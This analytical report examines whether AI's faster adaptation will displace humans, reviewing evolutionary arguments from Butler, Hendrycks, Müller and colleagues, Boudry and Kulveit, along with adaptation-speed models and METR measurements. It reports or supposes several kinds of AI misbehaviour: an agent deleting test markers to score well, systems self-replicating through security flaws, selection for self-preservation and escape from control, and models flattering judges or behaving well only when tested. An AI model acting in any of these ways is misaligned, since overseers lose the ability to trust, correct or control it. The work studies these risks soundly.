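# Does faster adaptation mean that AI will displace humans?

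## The claim and the terms needed to test it

Several writers have used evolutionary theory to predict what will happen to people as artificial intelligence (AI) advances. They note that a human generation lasts two or three decades, and that laws, professions and habits take years to change. AI developers, by contrast, release new systems every few months, and those systems do a growing share of the work of building their successors. They conclude that AI systems will displace humans, because AI systems adapt to their circumstances much faster than people and human institutions do, and whatever adapts faster eventually beats whatever adapts more slowly.

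Reduced to its steps, the inference is short:

1. AI adapts faster than humans do.
2. The faster adapter wins.
3. So AI displaces humans.

The argument depends mainly on its middle step, that the faster adapter wins. Few people would dispute that AI adapts faster in a loose sense, and how much faster is a matter of measurement. But the middle step is a general law, and it is false as stated. Bacteria have had shorter generations than animals for as long as animals have existed, yet animals have survived. The faster side wins only if some other condition also holds, and the debate about AI is largely about whether that condition holds. "Wins" is also ambiguous. It can mean growing faster, holding a larger share, or driving the other side out, and one side can grow faster without harming the other.

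### Speed of thought and speed of adaptation

People who call AI fast may mean any of three things. One is speed of thought, or how quickly a system finishes a task it can already do. In September 2026 OpenAI set roughly 10,000 AI agents to work at once on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) reports that the agents reached a solution in about 88 hours and spent another 17 checking it in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs. That is very fast thinking. A stock of candidate proofs varied and improved over those days, but the agents themselves need not have changed.

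Adaptation speed can also mean how fast a single system learns, as when a person picks up a trade or a developer trains an existing model further. Finally, it can mean how fast systems change from one generation to the next. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, a 2025 research project, AI agents rewrite their own code, test the new versions and keep the successful changes for later generations.

Only learning and change across generations count as adaptation. In this report, adaptation speed is how much a population, system or institution improves its fit to its circumstances per unit of calendar time. A chess program that moves in a millisecond but plays the same way every year has an adaptation speed of zero. Fast thought can still raise adaptation speed indirectly, by speeding up the work of building the next system.

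The unit of time matters, because biologists often count time in generations, and so do Lo and Zhao. Their model concerns lineages, which are lines of descent whose members pass on traits, such as a species, a craft tradition or a family of AI models. The environment changes once, permanently, and a lineage whose inherited behaviour no longer fits grows more slowly than it could. If each generation closes a tenth of the gap between its behaviour and the best behaviour, and passes on what it learned, the population in Lo and Zhao's simulations needs about 22 generations to cut the lost growth to one per cent of its initial level. If each generation closes only a hundredth of the gap, the population needs 223. A lineage that goes through ten generations for every one of its rival's therefore gains almost nothing if each generation learns a tenth as much.

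### When natural selection occurs

Change across generations can come from deliberate design, from selection, or from both. Most of the evolutionary arguments about AI are arguments about selection, which makes it important to know exactly when selection occurs. The biologist Richard Lewontin wrote what Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, calls perhaps the most commonly cited summary. According to Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, a population evolves by natural selection while three conditions hold:

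- **Variation:** its members differ in form, functioning or behaviour.
- **Differential reproduction:** members of different kinds survive and reproduce at different rates.
- **Inheritance:** parents that do well tend to have offspring that do well.

Lewontin's account allows any mechanism of inheritance, including genes and culture. It also applies to things other than organisms, such as RNA molecules copying in a test tube. In the presence of a chemical that interferes with copying, the ordinary molecule took 4.1 minutes to double in number and a mutant took 2.0. Without the chemical, both doubled every minute, so the mutant was fitter only when the chemical was present. Fitness is expected success in leaving copies or descendants in a given environment. A selection pressure is a feature of that environment, here the chemical, that makes some variants spread more than others.

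Being fit in this sense is different from being capable or good. One descendant in the Darwin Gödel Machine earned a perfect score on a test of honesty about tool use by deleting the markers the test relied on to detect invented tool use. It was very fit by the standard used to choose which agents to keep. Lo and Zhao prove more generally, for their model, that when the test measures the wrong thing, trying more variants brings the lineage to the wrong behaviour sooner.

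Scarcity is not on Lewontin's list, which matters for whether "faster" implies "wins". Lewontin notes that two strains of bacteria with more broth than they can use are already under selection if they divide at different rates. If the strains start in equal amounts and one doubles every 20 minutes while the other doubles every 30, then after an hour the faster strain has grown eightfold and makes up two thirds of the total. The slower strain has lost share, even though it has grown fourfold. One strain's growth can come at the other's expense only when the broth runs short. Two more terms describe that situation. Niche overlap is how far two populations need the same limited resources, and exclusion is when one competitor eliminates another that shares its resources.

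### Individuals, offspring and generations among AI systems

To apply these conditions to AI one has to decide what the individuals are, and there is more than one reasonable answer.

An individual could be a running copy of a model. A company with many users runs many copies of the same weights, the numbers set during training that determine how a model behaves. The offspring of a copy is another copy started from the same file. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, mean this kind of reproduction when they write that AI systems replicate through deployment, vary through training and compete for computing resources. But the copies are identical, and Hintze (2026), in *Self-Replicating Language Models*, points out that a model that only copies its own weights replicates without evolving. Copying can change how common each model is, since a model that customers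 prefer will come to run on more machines. Once that model has replaced the others, the population stays the same until somebody produces a new variant.

New variants come from training and from changes to the software around a model, so for most purposes an individual is better defined as a model version or as an agent's whole configuration of model, code, instructions and tools. Its offspring are modified versions of it, and a generation is one cycle of improvement. Lo and Zhao use these correspondences in their work on adaptation speed. Inheritance is looser than in biology because a successor may start from its parent's weights, learn from its parent's output, or take over little more than its makers' data and methods.

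Hintze built an example to which the biological terms apply directly. A small language model writes out a program that, when run, trains a new model on the program's own text. The new model then writes out the program in turn. The text is the genome, and errors in copying it are mutations. Hintze sampled 20 offspring in each of three generations. Of these, 14, 15 and 14 were exact copies, and every mutation among the rest broke the program. Hintze then added comments to the genome, which the program never executes. A mutant in which "ever" had become "evs." survived, and all 20 of its children carried the error. These models have at most about a million parameters. A large model that reproduced by training a child on its own output would pass on only part of its knowledge, and Hintze judges the process prohibitively expensive for now.

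The generation ratio is the number of generations one lineage passes through during one generation of the other, and it depends on what counts as an individual. Hendrycks (2023) relies heavily on this ratio in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* and expects that many AI generations could fit into minutes. If every new running copy counts as a generation, the ratio can already be that high, but no adaptation occurs across those generations. Counting model versions gives a much smaller ratio, but the models do change from one generation to the next.

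### Four kinds of displacement

"Displacement" covers at least four outcomes. Humans might go extinct or decline in numbers. They might lose their economic roles because AI does the work people now do for a living. Or they might lose control over the future, so that what happens no longer depends on what people want.

These forms of displacement can occur separately, as farm animals show. Sheep are numerous and have a secure economic role, but they have no control over their future, including which of them will breed. An article on Human Progress explains that human control over reproduction is what distinguishes domesticated animals from feral ones in biology. People could also hand nearly all paid work to machines and still decide, through their governments, which machines to build. Evidence that a faster adapter tends to take over jobs is therefore not evidence about extinction, and a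 species can survive but lose control over everything it cared about deciding.

### Butler, and Farmer and Belin

In June 1863, Samuel Butler wrote a letter to The Press, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, under the name "Cellarius". The letter, *Darwin Among the Machines*, makes most of the argument that machines will displace humans because they adapt faster. Butler compares the lever with the engines of the Great Eastern, a giant steamship, and contrasts the "gigantic strides" of machinery with the slow progress of animals and plants. Butler writes that it is only a question of time before machines hold "the real supremacy over the world".

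Butler did not expect extinction. People would live on under the machines as horses and dogs live under people, probably in more comfort than before. The reason is dependence, meaning how far one population needs the other to survive or reproduce. Machines need people to build, feed and repair them, so it is reasonable to suppose they will treat people kindly. This protection lasts only until machines can reproduce without help, and Butler remarks that people have every interest in bringing that about. The letter, whose solemn tone is partly a joke, ends with a call to destroy every machine immediately. Butler adds that if this is no longer possible, human servitude has already begun.

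In Butler's account, dependence saves people from extinction but leaves them without control. Lo and Zhao, who use Butler's sentence about kind treatment as their epigraph, object that dependence does not guarantee kindness, because an AI lineage can rely on human resources without gaining any advantage over rival lineages by treating people well. In their model, helpful behaviour spreads only if people direct their support to the systems that have helped them, and only while those systems still need it.

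In *Artificial Life* (1990; published as a book chapter in 1991), Farmer, a physicist at Los Alamos, and Belin, a lawyer, argued that machine evolution should be very fast. They predicted that within fifty to a hundred years people would design organisms able to reproduce and evolve on their own. On their account, Darwinian evolution is slow because variation is random and because creatures cannot pass what they learn directly to their young. Human culture avoids both limits because people design their innovations on purpose and teach what they have learned. Artificial organisms would be able to apply what they learn to their own construction as well. Farmer and Belin compare this to a giraffe that sees that its offspring would do better with longer necks and genetically engineers them that way.

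At first people would do the engineering for commercial reasons, much as they already redesign cars, and both humans and machines would benefit. Later the machines might redesign themselves. Farmer and Belin say that competition with humans may follow once economic and political pressure has produced machines that match or exceed human abilities. They do not derive this competition from the pace of change alone. They think the successors might be malevolent, especially if they descend from weapons, or might be "glorious, enlightened creatures".

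### What the evidence has to answer

A finding about speed is relevant to the claim only if it concerns learning or change across generations and the improvement is in something that matters to competition between AI and humans. For example, if machines get better at proofs every month, that does not by itself make them better at acquiring land.

Testing the claim also requires knowing what humans and AI systems are competing for. The slower bacteria in Lewontin's broth came to no harm while food was plentiful. People need food, water and living space, while AI systems need chips and electricity. How far these needs conflict has to be established case by case.

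Butler noticed that people and machines depend on each other. Machines have a reason to keep some people alive as long as they need them, but people can no longer switch off machines they depend on. It matters which side could do without the other, and whether that is changing.

The last question is who or what does the selecting. *Evolvable AI* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, 2026) distinguishes a breeder scenario, in which people decide which AI systems to copy and by what standard, from an ecosystem scenario, in which systems spread or vanish through open, undirected competition. Butler's letter describes the breeder scenario when it says that usefulness to people has done for machines what natural selection does for plants and animals. *The Selfish Machine* (Boudry and Friederich) treats AI as closer to a domesticated animal than a wild one, but agrees with *Evolvable AI* that superintelligent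 systems reproducing without human supervision could be a grave danger. The two papers differ over how close that is and how safe breeding would be in the meantime. *Reply to Boudry* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, 2026) argues that breeders can judge a complex system only by its outward behaviour, and that tests of behaviour can miss rare catastrophic failures. There is not yet an agreed way to tell when a deployment has passed from one scenario to the other, so *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* (Rana and Singh, 2026) calls for measurable thresholds.

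## Arguments that faster adaptation leads to displacement

The writers who take AI evolution most seriously each combine fast adaptation with another factor: competition between companies, imperfect control over copying, the physical needs of machines, or institutions that can function without people. When their arguments are laid out as numbered premises, the conclusions depend less on speed than their language suggests, and in one argument the conclusion barely depends on it.

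### Competition that selects for selfish systems

Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, and wrote the best-known argument of this kind. It has five steps:

1. Companies and armed forces compete, and those that hand more decisions to AI beat those that hand over fewer.
2. AI systems differ, new ones resemble old ones, and some spread more than others, so natural selection acts on them.
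3. Natural selection favours selfish systems.
4. AI generations are very short, so selection reshapes AI systems quickly, and their designers' intentions soon cease to matter. *(Speed enters here.)*
5. Selfish systems that are more capable than people take control of the future from them.

Step 1 is a gradual handover to AI. Hendrycks imagines a company whose AI has spent a year producing targeted advertisements from detailed human instructions. Nothing has gone wrong, so the managers start asking only for a new campaign based on past successes. Eventually companies give such systems access to bank accounts and the power to hire and fire. Rivals that resist lose business. In this account, people lose their economic roles before they lose control.

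For step 3, suppose two companies deploy similar agents. One company tells its agent never to break the law, and the other tells its agent not to get caught. The second agent may obey the law nearly all the time, but it can break the law when that is advantageous. It will tend to perform better, so companies will tend to copy it, even if nobody wants selfish AI. Self-preservation can spread in the same way, because owners will more readily switch off a system that is easy to switch off than one that is embedded in daily operations.

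Hendrycks calls any behaviour selfish if it spreads a system's own information at the expense of others, with or without intent. An AI that automates a task and leaves someone jobless is often selfish under this broad definition. So step 3 is almost trivially true of economic displacement, because employers copy the systems that save them wages. It is much less obvious for loss of control, because accounting software can put clerks out of work without seeking power over anyone.

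The arguments involve two kinds of speed, speed of thought and speed of change across generations. Hendrycks notes that microprocessors run between a million and a billion times faster than neurons. Even at the lower figure, a machine would have the equivalent of 11 days to think for every second a person has. Thinking faster makes AI a stronger opponent but does not make it adapt. For change across generations, Hendrycks expects that AI systems could modify their own code hundreds or thousands of times an hour.

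Steps 1 to 3 would hold even if AI adapted far more slowly. If new AI systems appeared once a decade, employers would still prefer cheap ones, and an agent free to cheat would have more options than an honest one. But selfish systems would spread later, and governments and companies would have more time to notice and respond.

Hendrycks makes a more important point about speed by comparing AIs with one another. He says that the systems their programmers constrain least will improve fastest and drift furthest from their intended nature. If safety checks slow a system's improvement, a race to improve AI systems will push developers to drop the checks, however slowly or quickly humans adapt. Hendrycks accepts that unprecedented global coordination could end the race and the selection it causes.

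### Evolvable AI and control over copying

*Evolvable AI*, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in April 2026, focuses less on markets and more on who controls reproduction. Viktor Müller, who studies the evolution of viruses, wrote it with Luc Steels, an AI researcher, and Eörs Szathmáry, a theoretical biologist known for work on major transitions in evolution, such as the step from single cells to many-celled organisms. They define evolvable AI as systems whose components, learning rules and deployment conditions can themselves undergo Darwinian evolution, according to the abstract reprinted by The Living Library.

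Much of their breeder scenario, in which people control copying, already exists. Boudry's *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* reviews their examples, including repeated variation and selection of prompts and whole models. The underlying technique, the genetic algorithm, dates from the 1960s. Engineers generate many candidate solutions, score them, and build the next round from the best.

The model case for the ecosystem scenario, in which nobody is in charge, is Tierra, a computer world where small programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry hold that selfish replication under such conditions reliably produces cheating, parasitism, deception and manipulation, even in very simple systems. They therefore expect danger before AI matches human intelligence. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological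 Research, supports their view with the example of the rabies virus, which manipulates mammals without any intelligence.

Their route to displacement can be set out like this:

1. AI systems will soon be able to vary, pass on their traits and multiply without people arranging it.
2. They will improve faster than organisms do, because they can inherit acquired traits, take over working parts from other systems and redesign themselves. *(Speed enters here.)*
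3. People will try to control their reproduction, but any imperfect control favours the variants that escape it.
4. AI systems and people share resources, so an efficient self-replicator will sooner or later divert resources that people need to survive.
5. AI will then replace humans or at least dominate them.

"Replace" in step 5 suggests extinction and "dominate" means loss of control.

The three shortcuts in step 2 raise adaptation speed in the full sense, because each increases how much a lineage improves per generation. First, a new model can start from weights that hold everything its predecessor learned, whereas a blacksmith's children do not inherit the blacksmith's strong arms. Second, systems can exchange parts. Bacteria often become resistant to a drug by taking up genes that very different bacteria have already evolved, and Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* (2026) describes how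 a language model might do something similar by predicting what function it needs to survive and replicate, then finding and incorporating code for it. Third, a system that understands its own workings can choose its changes instead of waiting for a lucky mutation.

Step 3 rests on an analogy with antibiotics. A drug that kills almost all the bacteria in a patient leaves the most resistant ones, and these start the next population. A clean-up that deletes almost all unauthorised copies of an AI would likewise leave the copies that hide best. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry conclude that people must keep absolute and complete central control over AI reproduction. Few systems of control in any field have met that standard. But selection for escape does not guarantee that escape succeeds, since the people in control can change their methods too, so the relative speed of the two sides matters.

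Step 4 introduces the harm, and it depends little on speed. Sharing was harmless to Lewontin's bacteria while food was plentiful. It would endanger people only if resources were scarce and something kept people from securing what they need.

### What machines need in order to persist

A more sweeping argument does without rival AI agents. It concerns fully autonomous AI, meaning machines able to maintain and reproduce all their own hardware, along with the mines, refineries, chip plants and power stations behind it. People who defend this argument reason as follows:

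1. Selection acts on anything whose effects help it to persist, in hardware as well as software, and whether or not a programmer intended it.
2. Even a single unified AI consists of many components that vary, and some of them persist and multiply more than others.
3. Machines and living bodies need different conditions. Making a chip, for example, involves melting silicon at about 1,400 °C.
4. Code can spread across the planet in seconds and new hardware can be ready in days, so selection among machines works fast. *(Speed enters here.)*
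5. No AI can take selection out of the world, because any code it writes for that purpose is itself subject to selection.
6. Over time, therefore, machines reshape the world to suit machines, and it stops being able to support people.

The displacement in this case is extinction, which would follow if step 5 is true, whether machines adapt quickly or slowly. Speed would affect only when it happens. The speed in step 4 also applies mostly to software, but the population under selection includes mines and power stations, which cannot be sent across the planet in seconds.

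In *The Selfish Machine*, a reply to Hendrycks, the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich object to step 5. They ask why a superintelligent system would submit to blind trial and error when it could plan its own development. Defenders of the argument can answer, correctly, that plans are subject to selection too, but this does not show that selection would override planning. Cells in an animal's body also vary and compete, and some become cancerous, yet most bodies suppress them for long enough to live and reproduce. Digital copying can be more accurate than cell division, and without variation there is nothing to select. Defenders therefore need to show that error correction must eventually fail across a whole industrial system.

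### Institutions that no longer need people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas, Ammann and colleagues, 2025) examines why economies, states and cultures serve people at all. Its argument does not depend on AI reproducing, competing or wanting anything.

1. These systems serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because the systems need people's labour and participation.
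2. AI gradually takes over the labour and thinking that people now contribute.
3. Institutions that do not need people have less reason to serve them, and people have less power to insist.
4. Losses in one area spread to others, since economic power influences politics and culture, and culture in turn influences both.
5. People permanently lose their influence over the future, even if no AI ever tries to seize it.

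The argument is that governments have reason to look after people they depend on. A government funded by its citizens' taxes has to keep them healthy and educated enough to work, and one that needs soldiers has to keep them willing to fight. If machines generate the tax revenue and do the fighting, those reasons disappear, whatever legal rights citizens have. Butler thought people would be safe while machines needed them. Kulveit and colleagues apply similar reasoning to institutions, and they worry about what happens when institutions no longer need people.

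None of the five steps compares how fast AI and humans adapt. AI has to become good enough and cheap enough to do the work, but the argument would still hold if that took a century. To protect themselves, people would have to secure their position through law or ownership while institutions still needed them, and a rapid change would leave less time for that.

Losing an economic role need not mean losing control, since many people who do no paid work, such as pensioners, still have votes and legal claims. But pensioners live among workers, officials and soldiers who could refuse to cooperate if a government abolished pensions. Kulveit and colleagues are concerned with a society in which hardly anybody's refusal would matter.

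### Domestication and selection for usefulness

*The Selfish Machine* makes the main reply to Hendrycks, arguing that step 3, the move from selection to selfishness, relies on two different meanings of natural selection. Hendrycks uses Lewontin's three conditions to show that selection will act on AI. But the evidence that selection produces selfish creatures comes from wild organisms, where selection is also blind, meaning that no intelligent agent chooses which individuals breed.

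Boudry and Friederich describe the difference using the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith's idea of a Darwinian space, in which a process can be more or less Darwinian along several dimensions. These include how accurately traits pass to offspring, whether small changes in design bring small changes in success, and whether success depends on an individual's own features or on luck. Boudry and Friederich give most weight to how far intelligent agents direct the process. AI developers partly understand what they are changing, make large leaps, and throw out systems they dislike.

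Dogs meet all of Lewontin's conditions, and many breeds are meek and obedient because owners killed aggressive dogs or kept them from breeding. Hendrycks sets aside the difference between natural and artificial selection as having little theoretical importance in biology. That is reasonable when deciding whether selection occurs, but the difference is decisive when predicting which traits selection will produce.

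Competition between companies does not automatically restore the argument for displacement. Airlines compete hard, yet flying has become much safer, because passengers avoid dangerous airlines and regulators punish them. The 1988 bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie exposed security failures that contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. Boudry and Friederich admit that AI, unlike aircraft, is opaque even to its makers, and that it has a far wider range of uses. They also stress that a domesticated system need not be safe. An army could breed AI to be lethal, as people have bred dogs to fight.

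Müller, Steels and Szathmáry argue that AI evolves faster because systems can exchange parts. Boudry and Friederich argue that this exchange tangles the lines of descent until natural selection "loses traction". They can both be right, because sharing speeds up improvement and also makes it harder to say which lineage is winning. But drug-resistant bacteria swap genes all the time and are still dangerous, so tangled descent offers people little protection.

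Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, extends the reply. Living things must constantly rebuild and feed themselves or die, and natural selection has given them drives that serve this end. AI systems don't rebuild or feed themselves. If the power failed, a language model would stop until the data centre's staff restored the supply. Heylighen expects AI to be submissive because users select technologies for usefulness. The resulting danger is flattery, as when a chatbot encourages a disturbed person's delusions.

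These replies explain well why present chatbots do not behave like wolves, but they do not address two kinds of displacement. Employers replace workers with AI because it is useful, so selection for usefulness speeds up the loss of economic roles. And a perfectly obedient AI workforce would make citizens just as unnecessary to a government as a selfish one would. The domestication reply therefore does not rebut Kulveit and colleagues' argument, and shows at most that whatever takes control need not be AI itself.

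### Cowen's request for a model

In the April 2023 Marginal Revolution post *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?*, the economist Tyler Cowen objected that Hendrycks had drawn an extreme conclusion from a series of verbal arguments. Cowen asked for a formal model of the kind that evolutionary biologists and economists routinely build.

People copy and recommend the AI systems that please them, at least in the early days. Most people do not look for ruthless employees, so it is unclear why they would look for ruthless software. People can also write contracts for AI like those that economists study between a principal, who wants a job done, and an agent, who does it. An owner who cannot watch an agent can still reward it for results. If the agent is indifferent to risk, its reward can depend entirely on the outcome, and it will work as well as the owner wants. If it dislikes risk,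 the owner has to shield it from some of the bad luck, and it will then shirk somewhat. If AI systems shirked completely, people would stop investing in them, and selection would remove the shirkers.

Cowen's demand is fair, and it exposes a gap in step 3, where Hendrycks assumes that an agent gains more by cheating than it loses when customers find out. But both of Cowen's mechanisms work only if people can recognise good results and can withhold the reward, which is why Cowen limits both to an early period. Researchers, including Lo and Zhao, have since built models of the kind Cowen wanted.

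### How breeding could turn into open competition

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry accept that breeders can shape AI, but they doubt that breeding will stay under control, partly because of the traits people are breeding for. Farmers bred cattle for milk and maize for larger cobs, and neither trait makes a population harder to control. But developers select AI for cognitive ability, and according to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, the three researchers worry that greater ability will also make systems better at deceiving people and escaping control.

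Boudry answers that programmers have selected chess programs for strength for decades, and the programs now far outplay any grandmaster without having become harder to control. The example shows that ability in one domain does not bring a desire for power. It is less reassuring about general-purpose agents, because a chess program can only choose moves. An agent that writes software and works across networks becomes more valuable as it gets better at finding ways around obstacles, and that skill also applies to its owners' restrictions.

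AI also has many breeders. When developers publish a model's weights, anyone can copy and alter it, and hobbyists, competitors and criminals all select for their own purposes. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry think this looks more like ecology than husbandry. Boudry replies that domestication has usually worked this way. Thousands of farmers and dog owners produced medieval crop varieties and dog breeds without a central plan, and their differing tastes led them to select for different traits. Varied tastes do make it less likely that all AI will converge on one dangerous type, but a single dangerous type may be enough. It would also be harder to remove than a vicious bull, which a farmer could slaughter, because nobody can recall every copy of a model's published weights.

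Selection also continues after a company releases a model. Even if the company selected for docility, a platform may favour whatever holds users' attention, and an attacker may favour whatever gets past security filters. Boudry sees these as cases of people breeding AI for bad ends, much as tobacco companies designed more addictive cigarettes. This is a sound point about responsibility, and it means that laws can target the people involved. It is less reassuring about control, because a system that a criminal bred to evade filters is as good at evading them as one produced by blind selection.

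A breeder can also select for the wrong thing without noticing. Developers train models by rewarding answers that people judge to be true or helpful. Hendrycks points out that a model that knows more than its judges can score higher by telling them what they expect to hear. The flattery that Heylighen predicts is a mild case of this. A more serious case would be a system that behaves well because it recognises a test. Boudry and Friederich reply that a system with a reason to hide its selfishness must already be selfish, so the objection is circular. They are right that selection for selfishness cannot start from deliberate concealment, but selection for looking good does not have to start there. Judges cannot select against a fault they miss, and the fault spreads if it improves a system's score.

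Boudry raises a different objection to talk of deception in *What Does AI Want?*, arguing that a moth with misleading wing markings benefits because its genes spread, whereas a deployed language model's future does not depend on whether it fools anyone. This is true of a single running copy but doubtful for a family of models, because customers' choices help determine which versions a company keeps and builds on. Boudry adds that deception lowers fitness because developers retrain models they find to be deceptive, but this applies only to the deception they detect.

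Finally, systems might begin copying themselves. Müller and colleagues cite experiments in which AI systems replicated without explicit prompting and copied themselves to other machines by exploiting security flaws. They acknowledge that evolution did not produce this ability, but argue that it opens the way to the ecosystem scenario. For that scenario to occur, the copies would also have to vary in ways that affect their spread, and keep running on machines whose owners want them gone. Testing the model alone would not settle whether these conditions hold, so Rana and Singh want regulators to assess the whole system of tools and permissions around it.

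### If some systems do escape

The two camps disagree less than their exchanges suggest. Boudry thinks it plausible that some AI will eventually reproduce in the wild, through accident or malice, and supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents. He also agrees that efforts to stamp them out would select for hardier ones, but he disputes that this would lead to human displacement. Computer viruses and antivirus software have been in an arms race for decades, and each side gains temporary advantages but neither wins for good. Similarly, parasites rarely wipe out their hosts. Boudry sees a threat to human survival only if a rogue system improves so quickly that it wins permanently before anyone can respond.

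Computer viruses are weak evidence for this. *The Selfish Machine* itself lists most of them as a marginal case of Darwinian evolution, because they copy themselves without a source of variation. Some do rewrite their own code, as Boudry notes, but defenders have mostly faced human programmers, not a population that redesigns itself. Boudry also mentions an exception to the rule about predators and prey. In the late Pleistocene, clever, well-equipped human hunters drove several species of large mammal to extinction because the animals could not keep up. He thinks escaped AI would face a different situation, because domesticated AI would help people hunt it down.

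That reply changes which speeds matter. If people can use AI to find and remove escaped systems, the contest is between those systems and people using AI they control, so the length of a human generation matters little. The controlled systems might have the advantage because they have more computing power and the cooperation of computer owners. But they might also be slower to deploy if people check each new version before trusting it. Even if the escaped systems are removed, people who depend on AI for protection have already given up some control.

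A disagreement about the burden of proof underlies this. Müller and colleagues argue that when expert opinion includes the possible collapse of society, policy must address the worst outcome in the range. Boudry answers that such precaution also harms people, and blames it for deaths from fossil-fuel pollution that nuclear power would have prevented. The dispute is about what governments should do under uncertainty, not how likely displacement is.

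### The premises still to test

Hendrycks's argument assumes that the traits that win contracts and customers also weaken human control. The airline industry shows that competition can favour safety when buyers can see accidents and regulators can punish airlines for them. Observing which AI systems people keep, copy and build on can show whether buyers of AI are in a similar position.

The argument by Müller, Steels and Szathmáry depends on two further premises. Escaped systems would have to get better at evading control faster than defenders got better at finding them, and they would have to compete with people for a scarce resource that people could not protect. Biologists have studied the first condition in fast-evolving pathogens and their hosts, and the second in competitors that share a food supply.

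The argument from machines' needs works only if selection among components overpowers any attempt to correct it. No fully autonomous industrial system exists, so we have to rely on indirect evidence from cases where a larger system has controlled selection among its parts or failed to.

The missing premise in Kulveit and colleagues' argument is that people lose political control once their labour is no longer necessary. We can partly test this premise against the history of groups whose work stopped being valuable to more powerful neighbours or rulers. If some of those groups kept their rights and land, we would need to know how, and whether they had to act before their labour lost its value.

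## How fast AI systems, people and institutions adapt

The first premise of the speed argument is that AI adapts faster than people do. No single measurement can show whether this is true, because it depends on how each side adapts and which human process is compared with AI. Human genes change slowly, but people also adapt by learning, teaching and experimenting, and these human abilities also make AI development fast.

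### What learning and search add to selection

Lo and Zhao calculate how much each of these abilities adds when a lineage's environment changes once, permanently. Their model could describe a plant whose seeds sprout either early or late. Each year, the weather kills either all the early seedlings or all the late ones. The lineage grows fastest in the long run if *f*, the fraction of seeds that sprout early, equals *p*, the fraction of years in which early seedlings survive. If all its seeds sprouted early, the first year that killed early seedlings would wipe it out.

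Growth regret is the growth a lineage loses in each generation because its behaviour does not fit its environment:

growth regret = *p* ln(*p*/*f*) + (1 − *p*) ln((1 − *p*)/(1 − *f*))

If *f* equals *p*, both logarithms are zero and the lineage loses no growth. If the climate then shifts so that early sprouting succeeds in 60 per cent of years instead of 40, but 40 per cent of the seeds still sprout early, growth regret is 0.6 ln(1.5) + 0.4 ln(0.667), or about 0.081. The lineage grows about 8 per cent less in each generation than one with the right mix. If the two started at the same size, the one with the wrong mix would typically be less than half as large after ten generations.

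Lo and Zhao simulate this change in a population where one member in 10,000 already has the right behaviour. They compare three ways of adapting:

| Mechanism | How behaviour improves | Generations until regret falls to 1% of its initial level |
|---|---|---|
| Darwinian | Selection among fixed behaviours | 145 |
| Lamarckian | Selection, plus learning that offspring inherit | 22 |
| Agent-directed, one variant | Selection and learning, plus a trial modification in each generation | 6.2 |
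| Agent-directed, ten variants | The same, keeping the best of ten modifications | 3.9 |

Darwinian evolution is slow because the minority with the right behaviour has to outgrow everyone else. If that minority starts out ten times rarer, adaptation takes about 28 more generations. If nobody has the right behaviour at the start, the population never adapts, because the model leaves out mutation.

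Lamarckian evolution is named after the naturalist Jean-Baptiste Lamarck, who thought that animals pass on traits they acquire during life. It is faster because the majority can improve instead of having to be replaced by the minority. In these simulations, each generation closes a tenth of the remaining gap. Agent-directed evolution adds a step before this learning, in which the lineage tries modified versions of its behaviour and keeps the best. Extra variants help less and less, because in this example no variant can close more than half the gap. They also save calendar time only if the lineage can test them in parallel, since testing them one after another makes each generation take longer.

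This ranking holds only if learning is reasonably effective. In the long run, learning beats selection alone only if each generation closes a larger share of the gap than the share of growth the lineage loses at the start, which is 7.8 per cent here. If each generation closes only one per cent, the population needs 223 generations, compared with 145 under selection alone. A little learning slows the population down because it makes the ill-fitted majority harder to outcompete, so the better-fitted minority's share stops growing before it can take over.

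This side effect can keep a minority from displacing a majority that started with the wrong behaviour. When each generation closes a tenth of the gap, the minority's advantage fades so quickly that the minority typically grows from 1 member in 10,000 to only about 1.5 in 10,000. The majority keeps almost all of its share because it learns.

The majority can catch up only because the environment changes once. If the best behaviour moved by a fixed step in every generation, a lineage that closed a tenth of the gap each time would end up about ten steps behind, and one that closed a hundredth would end up about a hundred steps behind. People adjusting to AI systems that keep improving also face continual change, so they may never catch up, and what matters is how far behind they can safely be.

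### Adapting quickly to the wrong target

A search also needs a way to decide which variant is best. Suppose the right share of early seeds is 60 per cent, but the evaluator gives higher scores to variants closer to 70. A lineage that starts at 40 improves until it reaches 60, then gets worse while its score keeps rising. It settles at 70, with a growth regret of about 0.023.

In Lo and Zhao's model, no amount of extra search removes this loss. Selection can still correct the population, because members that kept the right behaviour multiply faster. But their advantage is small, so in the example a minority of one in 10,000 would need roughly 400 generations to become half the population, while the search gets close to the wrong target in a few generations. The correction is slowest when the evaluator is only slightly wrong.

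A rising test score is evidence of fast adaptation only if the test measures something that matters outside the test. Telling whether it does is the main difficulty in measuring how fast AI improves.

### How fast AI systems improve on tests

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, publishes the best-known measure. It times skilled people on a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and then gives the same tasks to AI models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50 per cent time horizon as the length of task, in human working time, at which the model should succeed half the time. A model with a ten-hour horizon may take only minutes on a task that takes a person ten hours, and it fails on about half of such tasks.

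The horizon was about an hour in March 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that it now doubles about every 3.6 months, or increases tenfold each year. On a newer set of harder tasks with checkable answers, the best public models reach 27 hours.

The growth rate is more certain than the horizons. METR treats the human time for each task as exactly known, although it sometimes comes from a few attempts or an estimate. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for this uncertainty and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis. The horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the people METR timed were unusually fast or slow. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR timed stronger people on the harder tasks,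 a possibility that remains untested.

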